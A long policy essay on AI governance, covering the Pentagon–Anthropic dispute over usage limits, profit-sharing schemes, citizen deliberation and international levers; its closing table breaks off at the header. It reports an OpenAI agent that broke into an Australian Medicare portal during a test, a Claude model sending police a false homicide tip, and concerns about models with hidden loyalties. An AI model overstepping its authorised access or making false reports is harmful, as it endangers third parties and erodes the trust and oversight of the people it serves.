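Elected officials decide how a country fights, within the law, and answer to voters for the result. A supplier that forbids some lawful uses takes part in those decisions without answering to voters. If every supplier did so, one executive might refuse to help defend Taiwan and another might object to nuclear deterrence, and the country's defence policy would depend on whose software it had bought. Michael also worried that commanders could not rely on getting exceptions during combat. In a court declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits.

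This is a good argument for the department to buy from another supplier. Lin accepted that it could choose any supplier it liked, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The argument is a much weaker justification for an order that would have stopped a military contractor from using Claude to manage its payroll.

### The supplier's case

An election gives a government authority over its own forces, but it doesn't oblige a company to make whatever those forces want. Anthropic's objections were also partly technical. It thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and a manufacturer with such doubts has good reason to raise them before its product is used, because failures could kill people. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to obey the law gives little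 protection against them.

A company's right to refuse is strongest when the customer can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, so its refusal could not stop him from doing anything. If Anthropic had been the only capable supplier, or if all the developers had agreed on the same two limits, refusal would have amounted to a veto over military policy, even if the limits were wise.

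Each side also feared a danger that Davidson and his co-authors describe. The department worried about a model that would serve its maker's values during a war, a kind of hidden loyalty. Anthropic set its limits to guard against a model that would watch citizens or kill on the orders of whoever was in office. Anthropic did at least state the limits in its contract, so the department knew about them before it relied on Claude.

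### The division of powers each side needs

If the government may use AI for every lawful purpose, someone other than the executive has to decide what is lawful. Congress would need to pass rules on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and courts and congressional investigators would need access to secret programmes to check whether officials followed those rules. Otherwise the officials who want to use a model would also interpret the only limits on its use. The law would also need to let the government change suppliers, but prevent it from doing so as a punishment.

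The supplier's argument depends on there being several capable developers, so that one developer's refusal doesn't leave a country undefended. A developer would have to state its limits before the government relied on the model, and have no means of changing or disabling the model afterwards. The government would also need to be able to test the model for undisclosed restrictions. The department and its cloud providers already test each Claude model before approving it for use, though their tests could miss a well-hidden behaviour.

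These conditions could fail in a war if only one developer had a good enough model. Congress could prepare by passing a law that lets the government compel that developer to supply its model for a limited time, with payment and a judge's approval, and that states which uses remain forbidden even then. A public project would avoid the problem because the government would build its own models, but then no company could refuse. Individual scientists could still leave, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944 after he learned that Germany was not close to a bomb, but the work continued without him. Congress would therefore need to set legal limits on a public project and let the project's staff ask a court to enforce them.

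## Sharing the gains without sharing control

A government can leave AI companies in private hands and still seek some of their profits for the public, and in 2026 several developers offered a share before any law required it. Most of these offers would give people cash-flow rights but not control rights. Someone with only cash-flow rights gets richer when a developer's model sells well, but has no more power than before to delay its release.

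Money can make up for some effects of AI. A translator who loses half her income might prefer a yearly payment to a vote on the next model. But dividends are poor compensation for a catastrophe, which might also ruin the company that pays them. The OpenAI Foundation has rights to both a share of OpenAI's gains and control over the company, but the public doesn't choose the people who run the foundation.

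### What the developers have offered

| Offer | Who chooses the beneficiaries | Does it bind? | People abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's public benefit fund** | Anthropic | The first 5 percent, once stockholders approve; later additions are optional | Possible, not promised |
| **Anthropic founders' and employees' pledges** | Each donor | The founders can withdraw theirs | Possible, not promised |
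| **A government stake in OpenAI** | Congress and the president | No, it is only an idea | No |
| **SpaceX shares for children** | Musk and SpaceX | Only a conditional promise | Only children with a US Social Security number |

A month before the company's listing, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) set out the plan for the fund. The fund starts with 5 percent of the shares, and the board may add another 2 percent each time Anthropic's value rises by half. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports that the fund has received nearly 850 million shares and that the first addition becomes possible at about $124.50 a share. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026), which made the fund's holding worth about $75 billion.

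The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic controls the shares until the fund gives them away. An American private foundation generally has to pay out about 5 percent of its assets a year and publish its accounts, but this kind of company has to do neither. Anthropic says it chose this form so it could give in different ways, from grants to charities to direct payments to particular groups. In October it had not yet said who would run the fund. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the fund holds non-voting Class N shares and that none of the money had reached anyone by November.

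Anthropic's seven founders had earlier pledged 80 percent of their own equity, which *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) values at $112 billion. Keeping that pledge would not reduce the founders' control, because their majority of the votes doesn't depend on those shares. Employees have also pledged shares to charities of their choice, and Anthropic will match these gifts three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. Together with the fund, these pledges cover roughly 20 percent of Anthropic's shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

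Altman would let elected officials choose who benefits. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* that he suggested to the Trump administration that the government hold 5 percent of OpenAI and equal stakes in OpenAI's main American rivals. The shares could go into a sovereign wealth fund, which is an investment fund owned by a government. Altman has in mind something like Alaska's fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The idea became public in July, but VandeHei and Allen still called it preliminary in late October and thought it would probably need an act of Congress.

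Musk responded to Anthropic's fund by recommending that the shares go directly to the public. He promised every American child one SpaceX share, and in late November he and SpaceX raised this to two, worth about $18 billion in all, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk and SpaceX pledge two shares per U.S. child*. SpaceX owns xAI, so each child would get about $255 of stock in a company that builds AI as well as rockets. The shares would go into Trump Accounts, federal investment accounts for children, which parents must claim. International Business Times Australia's *Elon Musk Pledges SpaceX Shares To Every Active Trump Account* reports that SpaceX plans to transfer its share in December and Musk plans to transfer his after mid-June 2027. Families cannot refuse the stock, and they cannot sell it for five years. SpaceX says its gift depends on approvals from the government and others, according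 to Sostav's *Илон Маск решил вырастить новое поколение акционеров SpaceX*.

### Who defines the public good

The political philosopher Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that large-scale philanthropy is a form of power. Rich donors decide which problems matter without answering to voters, and the tax system helps them do it. In the most favourable case, an American who gives away $100 of shares bought for almost nothing avoids about $24 of federal tax on the gain and saves about $35 more by deducting the gift from other income. The treasury then bears more than half the cost of a gift to a charity the donor chose.

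TechCrunch interviews summarised by UA.News suggest that much of the Anthropic employees' money will go to AI safety research and to organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. These causes may need the money, but some AI safety groups examine or criticise AI companies, and a group that hopes for a grant from Anthropic's staff has a reason to be lenient with Anthropic.

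Reich would keep foundations because he thinks they can serve democracy through *discovery*, by paying for slow and risky experiments that politicians and companies avoid and that governments can later adopt or reject. Anthropic's fund could, for example, support workers displaced by AI in one city for five years and publish the results, whatever they showed. This is a good defence of trials but a weaker one of a permanent programme, because if the fund became the main support for people who had lost their jobs to AI, a company would be deciding who deserved help.

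Giving people money directly lets them decide what is good for them, which answers much of Reich's objection, but the donor still decides who benefits. Musk's gift treats eligible children equally, but he chose American children and the stock they would have to keep.

### When the government owns part of what it regulates

An elected government has a better claim to define the public good than a donor has, but owning part of a developer would give it a conflict of interest. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) also raises this problem. If OpenAI were worth $1.4 trillion, a 5 percent stake would be worth $70 billion, and a safety rule that cut the company's value by a fifth would cost the treasury $14 billion. If the government held 5 percent of several developers worth $10 trillion together, the same fall would cost it $100 billion. The fund's next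 accounts would show that loss, but no accounts would show an accident that the rule had prevented.

Politicians like investments they can boast about, even when a sensible treasury could ignore the money. The $14 billion is less than 0.3 percent of a year's federal revenue, or about $41 per American. Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake* reports that the government's 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, which cost $8.9 billion in August 2025, was worth $67 billion by July 2026. President Trump had already said that he should have asked for more. Artvoice also interprets OpenAI's offer as a signal that it wants Washington as a partner instead of a regulator. Whether or not Altman intended that, the stake would give the government an incentive to act as a partner.

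If the government held equal stakes in all the leading developers, it would have less reason to favour one of them. Like the investor who owns both A and B in the earlier example, it would have reason to want them to stop racing, but it might also want them to overcharge. Officials might also be less welcoming to a new competitor in which the public owned nothing.

Congress could reduce the conflict by separating the fund's managers from the regulators and requiring the managers to sell the shares gradually and diversify. It could also accept non-voting shares without giving up much, because five percent of the votes would rarely decide anything. The Commerce Department owned no shares in Anthropic when it made the company withdraw two models in June. The public can therefore receive money through a fund and keep control through the law, as long as the fund doesn't make officials less willing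 to use the law.

### Whether taxation avoids the conflict

A tax on profits also gives the government a financial interest in AI companies doing well, possibly a larger one than an equity stake would. Suppose investors value OpenAI at $1.4 trillion because they expect it to pay the 21 percent federal tax on all its profits. Those profits would be worth about $1.77 trillion before tax, and the treasury's share would be about $372 billion. If a safety rule reduced the profits by a fifth, the treasury would lose about $74 billion, more than five times the $14 billion it would lose on a 5 percent stake.

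But the treasury taxes every other company too. If an AI agent shuts down an airline's booking system, the airline pays less tax, so even officials who care only about revenue have some reason to prevent it. If a rule drives customers from OpenAI to an American rival, the rival pays the tax instead. Taxation therefore gives the government a stake in the whole economy, which is closer to the public interest than a 5 percent stake in one developer. This advantage shrinks if a few AI companies come to provide most of the revenue, the danger that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes.

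Taxes also apply to companies that would never volunteer to share their gains, and legislators choose both the rate and the beneficiaries. However, a developer that spends nearly all its revenue on computing can be worth trillions and report little taxable profit. The economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman proposed in 2022 that large companies pay 0.2 percent of the value of their stock each year, in new shares if they lack cash. A company worth $1.4 trillion would owe $2.8 billion a year. If it always paid in shares and the government kept them, the government would own nearly 5 percent of the company after 25 years and face the original conflict again, so it would do better to sell them.

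### Promising a windfall in advance

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and five co-authors, proposes that AI developers sign a contract in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become so large that only a transformative advance in AI could explain them. The rate would rise in bands, like an income tax, as profits grew relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

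With world output at $120 trillion and an illustrative set of rates, a company that earned $2.4 trillion in a year, or 2 percent of world output, would pay:

| Band of profit | Share of world output | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up to $120 billion** | Up to 0.1 percent | 0 | 0 |
| **$120 billion to $1.2 trillion** | 0.1 to 1 percent | 1 percent | $10.8 billion |
| **$1.2 trillion to $12 trillion** | 1 to 10 percent | 20 percent | $240 billion |
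| **Above $12 trillion** | Above 10 percent | 50 percent | 0 |

The total is about $251 billion, which is a tenth of the profit, or about $30 for each person on Earth. If the company paid out all its profits, a 5 percent stake would bring in more than the clause at any profit below about $1.5 trillion, and less above that. The clause is therefore insurance against an extreme outcome, and a company that earned $100 billion by replacing millions of workers would owe nothing under it.

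Signing a windfall clause costs a developer little while a windfall seems unlikely, and it might earn goodwill. The main objection is that the promise may no longer hold when large payments come due. A company with 2 percent of world output could afford years of litigation, move profits to an affiliate that had not signed, or renegotiate. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that going to its non-profit. When it restructured in October 2025, it removed the cap and the non-profit got an ordinary stake instead. A windfall clause would need someone with the right to sue and no reason to accept a small settlement.

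O'Keefe and his co-authors want the money to benefit humanity as a whole, which would include people abroad. The contract would still have to specify who distributes the money, and a developer that controlled the distribution would face Reich's objection on a much larger scale.

### Buying in through the share market

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes sharing the gains from AI through ordinary ownership instead of gifts. Private companies would build advanced AI under stronger but largely conventional regulation, and people around the world could buy shares in them. Bostrom compares this with a Manhattan Project and a CERN for AI, and thinks it would be easier to start soon because company law and share markets already exist. It could also make a race between countries less hostile, because people whose pension funds own part of a foreign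 developer would gain if it succeeded.

Poor people can't buy many shares. If a developer's shares rise tenfold, someone who invested $100 gains $900 and someone who invested $100,000 gains $900,000. The girl in Azerbaijan gains nothing unless somebody invests for her, and the governments of the poorest countries are the least able to do so. Bostrom could answer that a secret national project would leave foreigners with no stake at all. That is a good reason to prefer open investment to such a project, but not a reason to treat open investment as a substitute for taxes or transfers.

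Who shares the gains also depends on when the public can invest. In May 2026 private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026), six months before the public could buy its shares on an exchange. Most of the company's growth up to then had enriched its founders, staff and early backers.

Open investment also spreads money more readily than control. Amazon and Google together own about 28 percent of Anthropic's stock, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*, all of it in shares without general voting rights. Zinner points out that Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights that their shares don't give them, though this doesn't show that they have used those rights to pressure the company. A pension fund in Nairobi has no such contract. It can buy shares with votes, but the founders' single share outweighs all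 of those shares combined. If the fund had owned Anthropic shares in June, it would have kept its claim on the company's profits while the US government barred the fund's members from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

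## What part citizens can play

People who own no shares in AI companies can still try to influence developers as citizens, but much of what companies and politicians call public input gives the public no power. A poll records what people think, usually before they have studied the subject. A *mini-public* is a group chosen by lot to represent a population. Its members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations, which show what people might think if they had time to learn. A developer can also ask people how its model should behave and train the model on their answers. Citizens have power over a decision only if someone must follow the result of their input, as after a binding vote.

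### What "democratising AI" can mean

*Democratising AI* distinguishes four kinds of democratisation (of use, development, profits and governance) and gives governance priority because it covers decisions about the other three. About a thousand volunteers took part in development by building BLOOM, an open language model, but the public might not want every model to be open. A tool that designs drugs can also design poisons, so people might want only licensed laboratories to use it and everyone to be able to buy the medicines. They lose that choice if the model becomes public before they decide. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but somebody leaked them within a week.

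Americans view AI's effect on their own lives more favorably than its effect on society. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57 percent said AI was bad for society, but 50 percent said it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A developer therefore can't treat its number of users as a measure of public consent.

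### What Americans told pollsters

The comparison below uses Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Quinnipiac's sample size comes from Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

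| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fox News**, May | 1,002 registered voters | Which should regulation put first? | Protecting the public 80%, promoting innovation 19% |
| **AI Policy Institute**, June | 1,007 likely voters | Should the most powerful systems have a guaranteed off switch? | Yes 86% |
| **Quinnipiac**, September | 1,202 adults | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
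| **Quinnipiac**, September | The same adults | What should US companies do about the pace of development? | Stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |
| **AP-NORC**, October | US adults | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

Support for a pause depends heavily on the question. In the Wall Street Journal poll that Austin cites, 63 percent favoured a pause. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, found just under two thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove safety. When Quinnipiac also offered slowing down as an option, 30 percent supported stopping. Some people apparently accept a pause when it is the most cautious choice on offer but would prefer something milder. A senator could therefore cite a poll to show either that most Americans want a pause or that most don't.

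These polls also didn't make people choose between things they wanted. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69 percent said staying ahead of China was important, but Claims Journal points out that nobody knows how they would rank this against safety.

The polls also don't show whom Americans would trust to write the rules. Three quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but about four in ten Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI. In January, 63 percent of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the development of advanced AI, Americans preferred international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies to technology companies.

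Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. In 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries. In the median country, 34 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, 16 percent were more excited than concerned, and 42 percent were equally concerned and excited. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with only 16 percent of South Koreans. A limit on the speed of AI development that suited American opinion might therefore have little support elsewhere.

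### What the midterms decided

Elections let citizens choose who governs, but they show much less about what voters want those people to do. In an NBC exit poll, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a major factor. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the economy, prices, corruption and the state of democracy still mattered more. Voters can call several issues major, so the 56 percent did not all choose a candidate because of AI. Lau and colleagues think voters gave lawmakers a mandate to address AI, but find it unclear what that mandate calls for. A Democrat who promised cheaper electricity and one who promised to ban superintelligence could both claim to have it.

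The local ballot measures were much more specific. On 3 November, voters in ten states considered 41 measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other trackers give slightly different totals. Many measures applied only to sites that would draw more than 25 megawatts, or only for a limited period, such as 180 days. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that one Kansas measure placed a ten-year ban on the data centres that use the most water and allowed only another public vote to reverse it.

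Citizens started more than half of these measures, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* describes how residents of Upper Sandusky, Ohio, petitioned for a limit after a company proposed a $900 million data centre. They submitted 301 signatures, of which officials accepted 192, and then learned they needed 212. With hours left, they collected 50 more, of which officials accepted 37. In November, over 76 percent of voters backed the limit.

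These votes authorise a town to refuse a building. Residents have a strong claim to that decision because they would live with the noise and might pay more for power and water. But the votes don't authorise anyone to limit what a developer trains or releases. A company refused in Ohio can build in another state, and state law may protect projects that already have approval. *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues) counts 265,967 votes on the local measures, 77 percent of them for restrictions. That is fewer than one vote for every thousand Americans. If enough towns refuse, they could slow AI development by making computing scarce, regardless of whether any particular model was dangerous.

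### A constitution from a thousand people

A few developers have asked the public how their models should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology. Anthropic already trained its Claude models to prefer answers that fitted a list of principles its staff had compiled. The experiment used a list from the public instead.

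The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who mirrored the population by age, gender, income and region, but left out people with no familiarity with generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and most had to vote at least 30 times before adding their own statements. The researchers removed duplicates and anything nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

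To choose among these, software sorted the voters into two groups by their patterns of opinion. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it. If 95 percent of one group agreed but only 40 percent of the other, the score was 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. If 86 percent of both agreed, it was about 0.74. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so a small group that strongly disagreed could keep a statement out. This partly answers the objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. But it protects only minorities that the software identifies as a group. If a tenth of the participants objected to a statement but were spread evenly between the two groups, the statement would score 0.81 and pass.

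About half the ideas in the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's. The public emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their principles, one with the public's and the other with Anthropic's. The models were about equally good at language and mathematics, and people who compared them noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while Anthropic's model refused to answer.

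None of these tests measured whether the model obeyed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow individual principles in their constitutions. Huang and colleagues also let the model decide what to do when principles conflicted, although people with the same values often disagree about how to resolve such conflicts.

Anthropic adopted little of the result. In March 2024 it said it had added a principle on disability rights to Claude's constitution because of the experiment. Its staff, with comments from outside experts, wrote the much longer constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026.

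In 2023 OpenAI gave $100,000 to each of ten teams to design ways of collecting "democratic inputs" to AI, and in early 2024 it set up a team to build on their work. One of the funded projects, by Andrew Konya and colleagues, had Americans discuss online how a chatbot should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. Software turned their points of agreement into guidelines, which experts and the public then revised. Between 75 and 81 percent of participants supported the final versions. In August 2025 OpenAI compared its Model Spec with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world and changed some passages, but it declined or postponed other changes that participants preferred.

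Both companies let the public suggest rules but kept the final decision. *Democratic AI is Possible* treats such projects as first steps and proposes "Democracy Levels", milestones that outsiders could use to judge how much of a decision a company has handed over.

### What changes when people deliberate

In 2019 two citizens' juries met in Coventry and Manchester to consider whether an AI system should have to explain its decisions if that made it less accurate. Britain's data protection regulator helped sponsor the juries. Each jury had 18 members, who heard evidence and argued for five days. They then chose, in four situations, between systems with different mixes of accuracy and explanation.

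The jurors preferred accuracy to explanations when AI was used to diagnose strokes or match kidney donors. They thought explanations were at least as important as accuracy in screening job applicants and in criminal justice, partly because a rejected applicant could learn from one. Professionals had often assumed that patients would insist on explanations. A poll asking whether AI should explain its decisions would probably have missed this distinction, since most people would have said yes.

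Two groups of 18 are too small to measure how far deliberation changes opinions. A larger American experiment in 2019 measured this on other subjects by bringing more than 500 voters together for a long weekend and comparing them with similar people who stayed at home. Before the discussions, 79 percent of the Republicans who took part wanted undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States. Afterwards, 40 percent did. If opinions on AI can move as far, politicians should be cautious about basing permanent rules on a poll.

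The British juries informed the regulator's guidance, and an Irish assembly went further by helping to change the constitution. Between November 2016 and April 2017, 99 citizens chosen to mirror the electorate spent five weekends considering Ireland's constitutional ban on most abortions, in meetings chaired by a judge. Of those voting, 64 percent recommended allowing abortion for any reason, at least in early pregnancy. A parliamentary committee took up the assembly's proposals, and in May 2018 about 66 percent of voters agreed to remove the ban.

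The Irish assembly could not change anything itself. Its advice mattered because parliament was willing to act on it and the constitution required a referendum. The referendum also gave a vote to everyone who had not been selected.

### Objections to mini-publics

Most citizens can't explain how a model is trained, so critics doubt that they should decide how much risk is acceptable. An organiser can reduce this problem by asking experts to estimate the danger and citizens to decide how much of it to accept. The British jurors didn't need to understand neural networks to choose between a better diagnosis and a clearer explanation. Opposing sides should also choose some of the witnesses, and the citizens should be able to call others. But if the experts can't tell whether a model is dangerous, citizens can only decide whether the developer should have to show that it is safe or the public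 should bear the risk.

Sponsors can also control the result through the questions they ask. In 2023 Meta asked people in four countries how chatbots should give advice and behave towards users, but left its executives to decide whether to publish a model's weights. Even well-meant choices about what to ask can matter later. In the Anthropic experiment, the researchers removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not report anything. Three years later, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

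In Belgium's German-speaking region, a standing council of citizens drawn by lot has chosen the topics for citizens' assemblies since 2019. Petitions like the one in Upper Sandusky can also force a question onto the agenda, though they favour people with time to collect signatures.

Governments often ignore what citizens recommend. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a French climate convention "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them. The convention's 150 members later gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. British Columbia avoided this in 2004 by promising in advance to hold a referendum on whatever voting system its citizens' assembly proposed. The government kept its promise, and 57.7 percent of voters supported the proposal, just short of the 60 percent it needed. A law can bind a regulator to a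 commitment like this, but a company's own consultation cannot bind the company, however it is designed, because the company can change the rules afterwards, as it can with its safety framework.

Deliberation is also slow. Konya and colleagues showed that an online process with more than 1,500 people could take two weeks and cost about $10,000, but its participants did not spend days questioning witnesses. A full assembly, however it was designed, could not study a new model in the ten days before a rival's launch. But citizens could set a standard in advance for evaluators to apply to each model.

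### How citizens could set a release threshold

Suppose Congress wanted citizens to decide how dangerous a model may be when a developer releases it. The process could work like this:

1. Congress passes a law that defines the harm, for example an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. It bars developers from releasing a frontier model if the risk of such an incident exceeds a threshold set by a citizens' assembly.
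2. An independent commission selects 151 adults by lot, matching the country by age, sex, region, education and attitude to AI. It pays them and covers childcare. Nobody who works for a developer may serve, and members may not take a job with one for two years afterwards.
3. The members meet for six weekends in two separate groups that hear the same witnesses. Developers choose a third of the witnesses, their critics choose a third, and the members choose the rest.
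4. Each member secretly writes down the highest risk they would accept. The middle answer becomes the threshold.
5. Government evaluators translate the threshold into tests. The members reconvene to hear criticism of the tests and can send them back.
6. The regulator must issue the threshold as a binding rule, unless it would break the law. Congress can overturn it only by passing another law.

Using the middle answer instead of the average stops a few members from dominating. A protest answer of "zero" would count no more than any other answer below the middle. With 151 people drawn purely by lot, the middle answer would fall between the 42nd and 58th percentiles of informed public opinion about 95 percent of the time. The error could be larger in practice, because people who accept the invitation may differ from those who decline it, and a persuasive member can sway the whole group. If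 the two groups reached very different answers, the commission would know that something other than the evidence had influenced them, and it could convene a third.

The members would need to know how many models developers were likely to release. With 30 releases a year, a risk of 1 in 1,000 for each model means about a 3 percent chance of at least one such incident that year. At 1 in 10,000, the chance would be about 0.3 percent. It would be safer to have the assembly choose a yearly limit on the total risk from all developers and let the regulator divide it among them.

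Evaluators can't yet estimate such small risks reliably, and developers would have good reason to dispute every estimate. The law should therefore require at least two independent estimates, use the highest, and make the developer wait if the evaluators can't show that the risk is below the threshold. A new assembly could review the threshold every two years. Between reviews, the regulator could tighten it in an emergency but not loosen it, so developers couldn't get round the assembly by lobbying the regulator.

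Courts might object to the scheme. The US Constitution lets only properly appointed officers exercise significant federal power, so the head of the regulator would have to sign the rule. A judge might still think the law left that person too little choice. Congress could reduce the risk by letting the regulator reject the threshold if it published its reasons, but the assembly would then be closer to an adviser. A state with ballot initiatives, such as California, could instead put the assembly's threshold to a statewide vote.

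The threshold would also apply only to releases, so a developer could still use a more dangerous model internally unless Congress extended the law. And all 151 members would be American, even though a model released in San Francisco could shut down a hospital in Nairobi.

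## Who decides for people outside the developers' home countries

A citizens' assembly that set a safety threshold for the United States would include no Australians, yet in June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. After the agent failed to get non-public data from a federal health institute, it found a way to run commands without a password on the server of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It opened internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

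The government objected strongly to the delay in hearing about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* dates the events from official documents. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, about eight weeks after it happened, but waited until 10 September to email the agency that runs the portal, using an inbox for tips from the public. Staff noticed the message a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI had sent it. A law requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have brought that email forward by about 26 days. It would not have shortened the first eight weeks, when apparently nobody in Australia had noticed anything and OpenAI had not yet looked.

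### What Australia could do about it

When a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October, Altman declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). An Australian committee can summon a witness who is in Australia, but it has no practical way to compel one in San Francisco. The hearing was still useful, because Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in if OpenAI had not sent the email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Parliament got the detailed timeline from its own government, which tabled almost 100 pages of emails and texts in November after a senator asked for them.

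The law gave officials few options. Privacy rules protect personal information, but the agent apparently saw none. Australia's Criminal Code forbids unauthorised access to restricted data, but a prosecutor must show that the accused intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI says it did not intend what the agent did, and nobody can charge the agent. A company can also be guilty if its culture tolerated the offence, though that would be hard to prove. A government taskforce is considering whether anyone broke the law and whether the law suits AI agents, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

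The Australian government took the portal offline, started a review of its own systems and plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. It is also considering compulsory reporting of AI incidents, which Kwon said OpenAI would welcome. But Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that the government wants American AI companies to invest in Australia, and that Washington has already criticised Australia's ban on social media for children under 16 and its other rules for technology companies. Both make a severe penalty less likely.

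### Levers without a frontier developer

Nearly every country, like Australia, lacks a frontier developer to regulate. Its government can still bar foreign developers from selling their products there until they meet certain conditions, as the EU does under its AI Act. This works when complying costs a developer less than leaving the market. If Australia provided, say, 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue, that share would have been worth about $665 million in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic would pay for a $5 million audit to keep that revenue, but it would be unlikely to delay a model worldwide. Countries that together provided 30 percent could demand much more.

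Privacy regulators have changed a developer's conduct before. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, added privacy notices and a way to object to the use of personal data, and restored the service about four weeks later. But neither privacy law nor a sales ban would have kept the agent out of the Medicare portal, because OpenAI had not released the model and the agent reached the portal over the internet.

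If ten governments bought AI services together, their contract could require the supplier to tell them within three days about any intrusion by any of its models, including unreleased ones. They could sue under their own law if the supplier broke the contract, without waiting for Congress to act. The supplier could refuse these terms, but it would lose all ten customers.

A few countries have influence over AI developers because they supply something the developers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the Netherlands doesn't fully control who ASML sells to. American restrictions already stop ASML from selling its newer machines to China, according to UDN's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI*. UA.News' *US and EU to resume talks on China* reports that a bill in Congress could force ASML to stop servicing equipment there too. Withholding machines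 to put pressure on American developers would also hurt the Dutch, because ASML would lose the sales.

Countries that offer land and electricity for data centres can set conditions on how companies use them, but the United States can withhold the chips. On 16 November it announced that shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule was aimed at Chinese firms that rent computing power abroad, but a Malaysian company also needs a US licence to build a data centre with these chips, while an American company in the same town may not need one.

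Treaties can create duties that a small country could not impose alone. In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl disaster until Swedish instruments detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to promptly notify other states that a nuclear accident could affect. A similar treaty on AI would have required the US government to tell Australia about the break-in, provided that OpenAI had told the US government first.

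### Four jobs for an international body

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and co-authors, compares possible bodies by function. People often propose "an IAEA for AI" or "a CERN for AI" without saying which of the original body's powers they want to copy, and different functions require very different access.

| Function | Existing example | What the body would need to verify | What it would need from members |
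|---|---|---|---|
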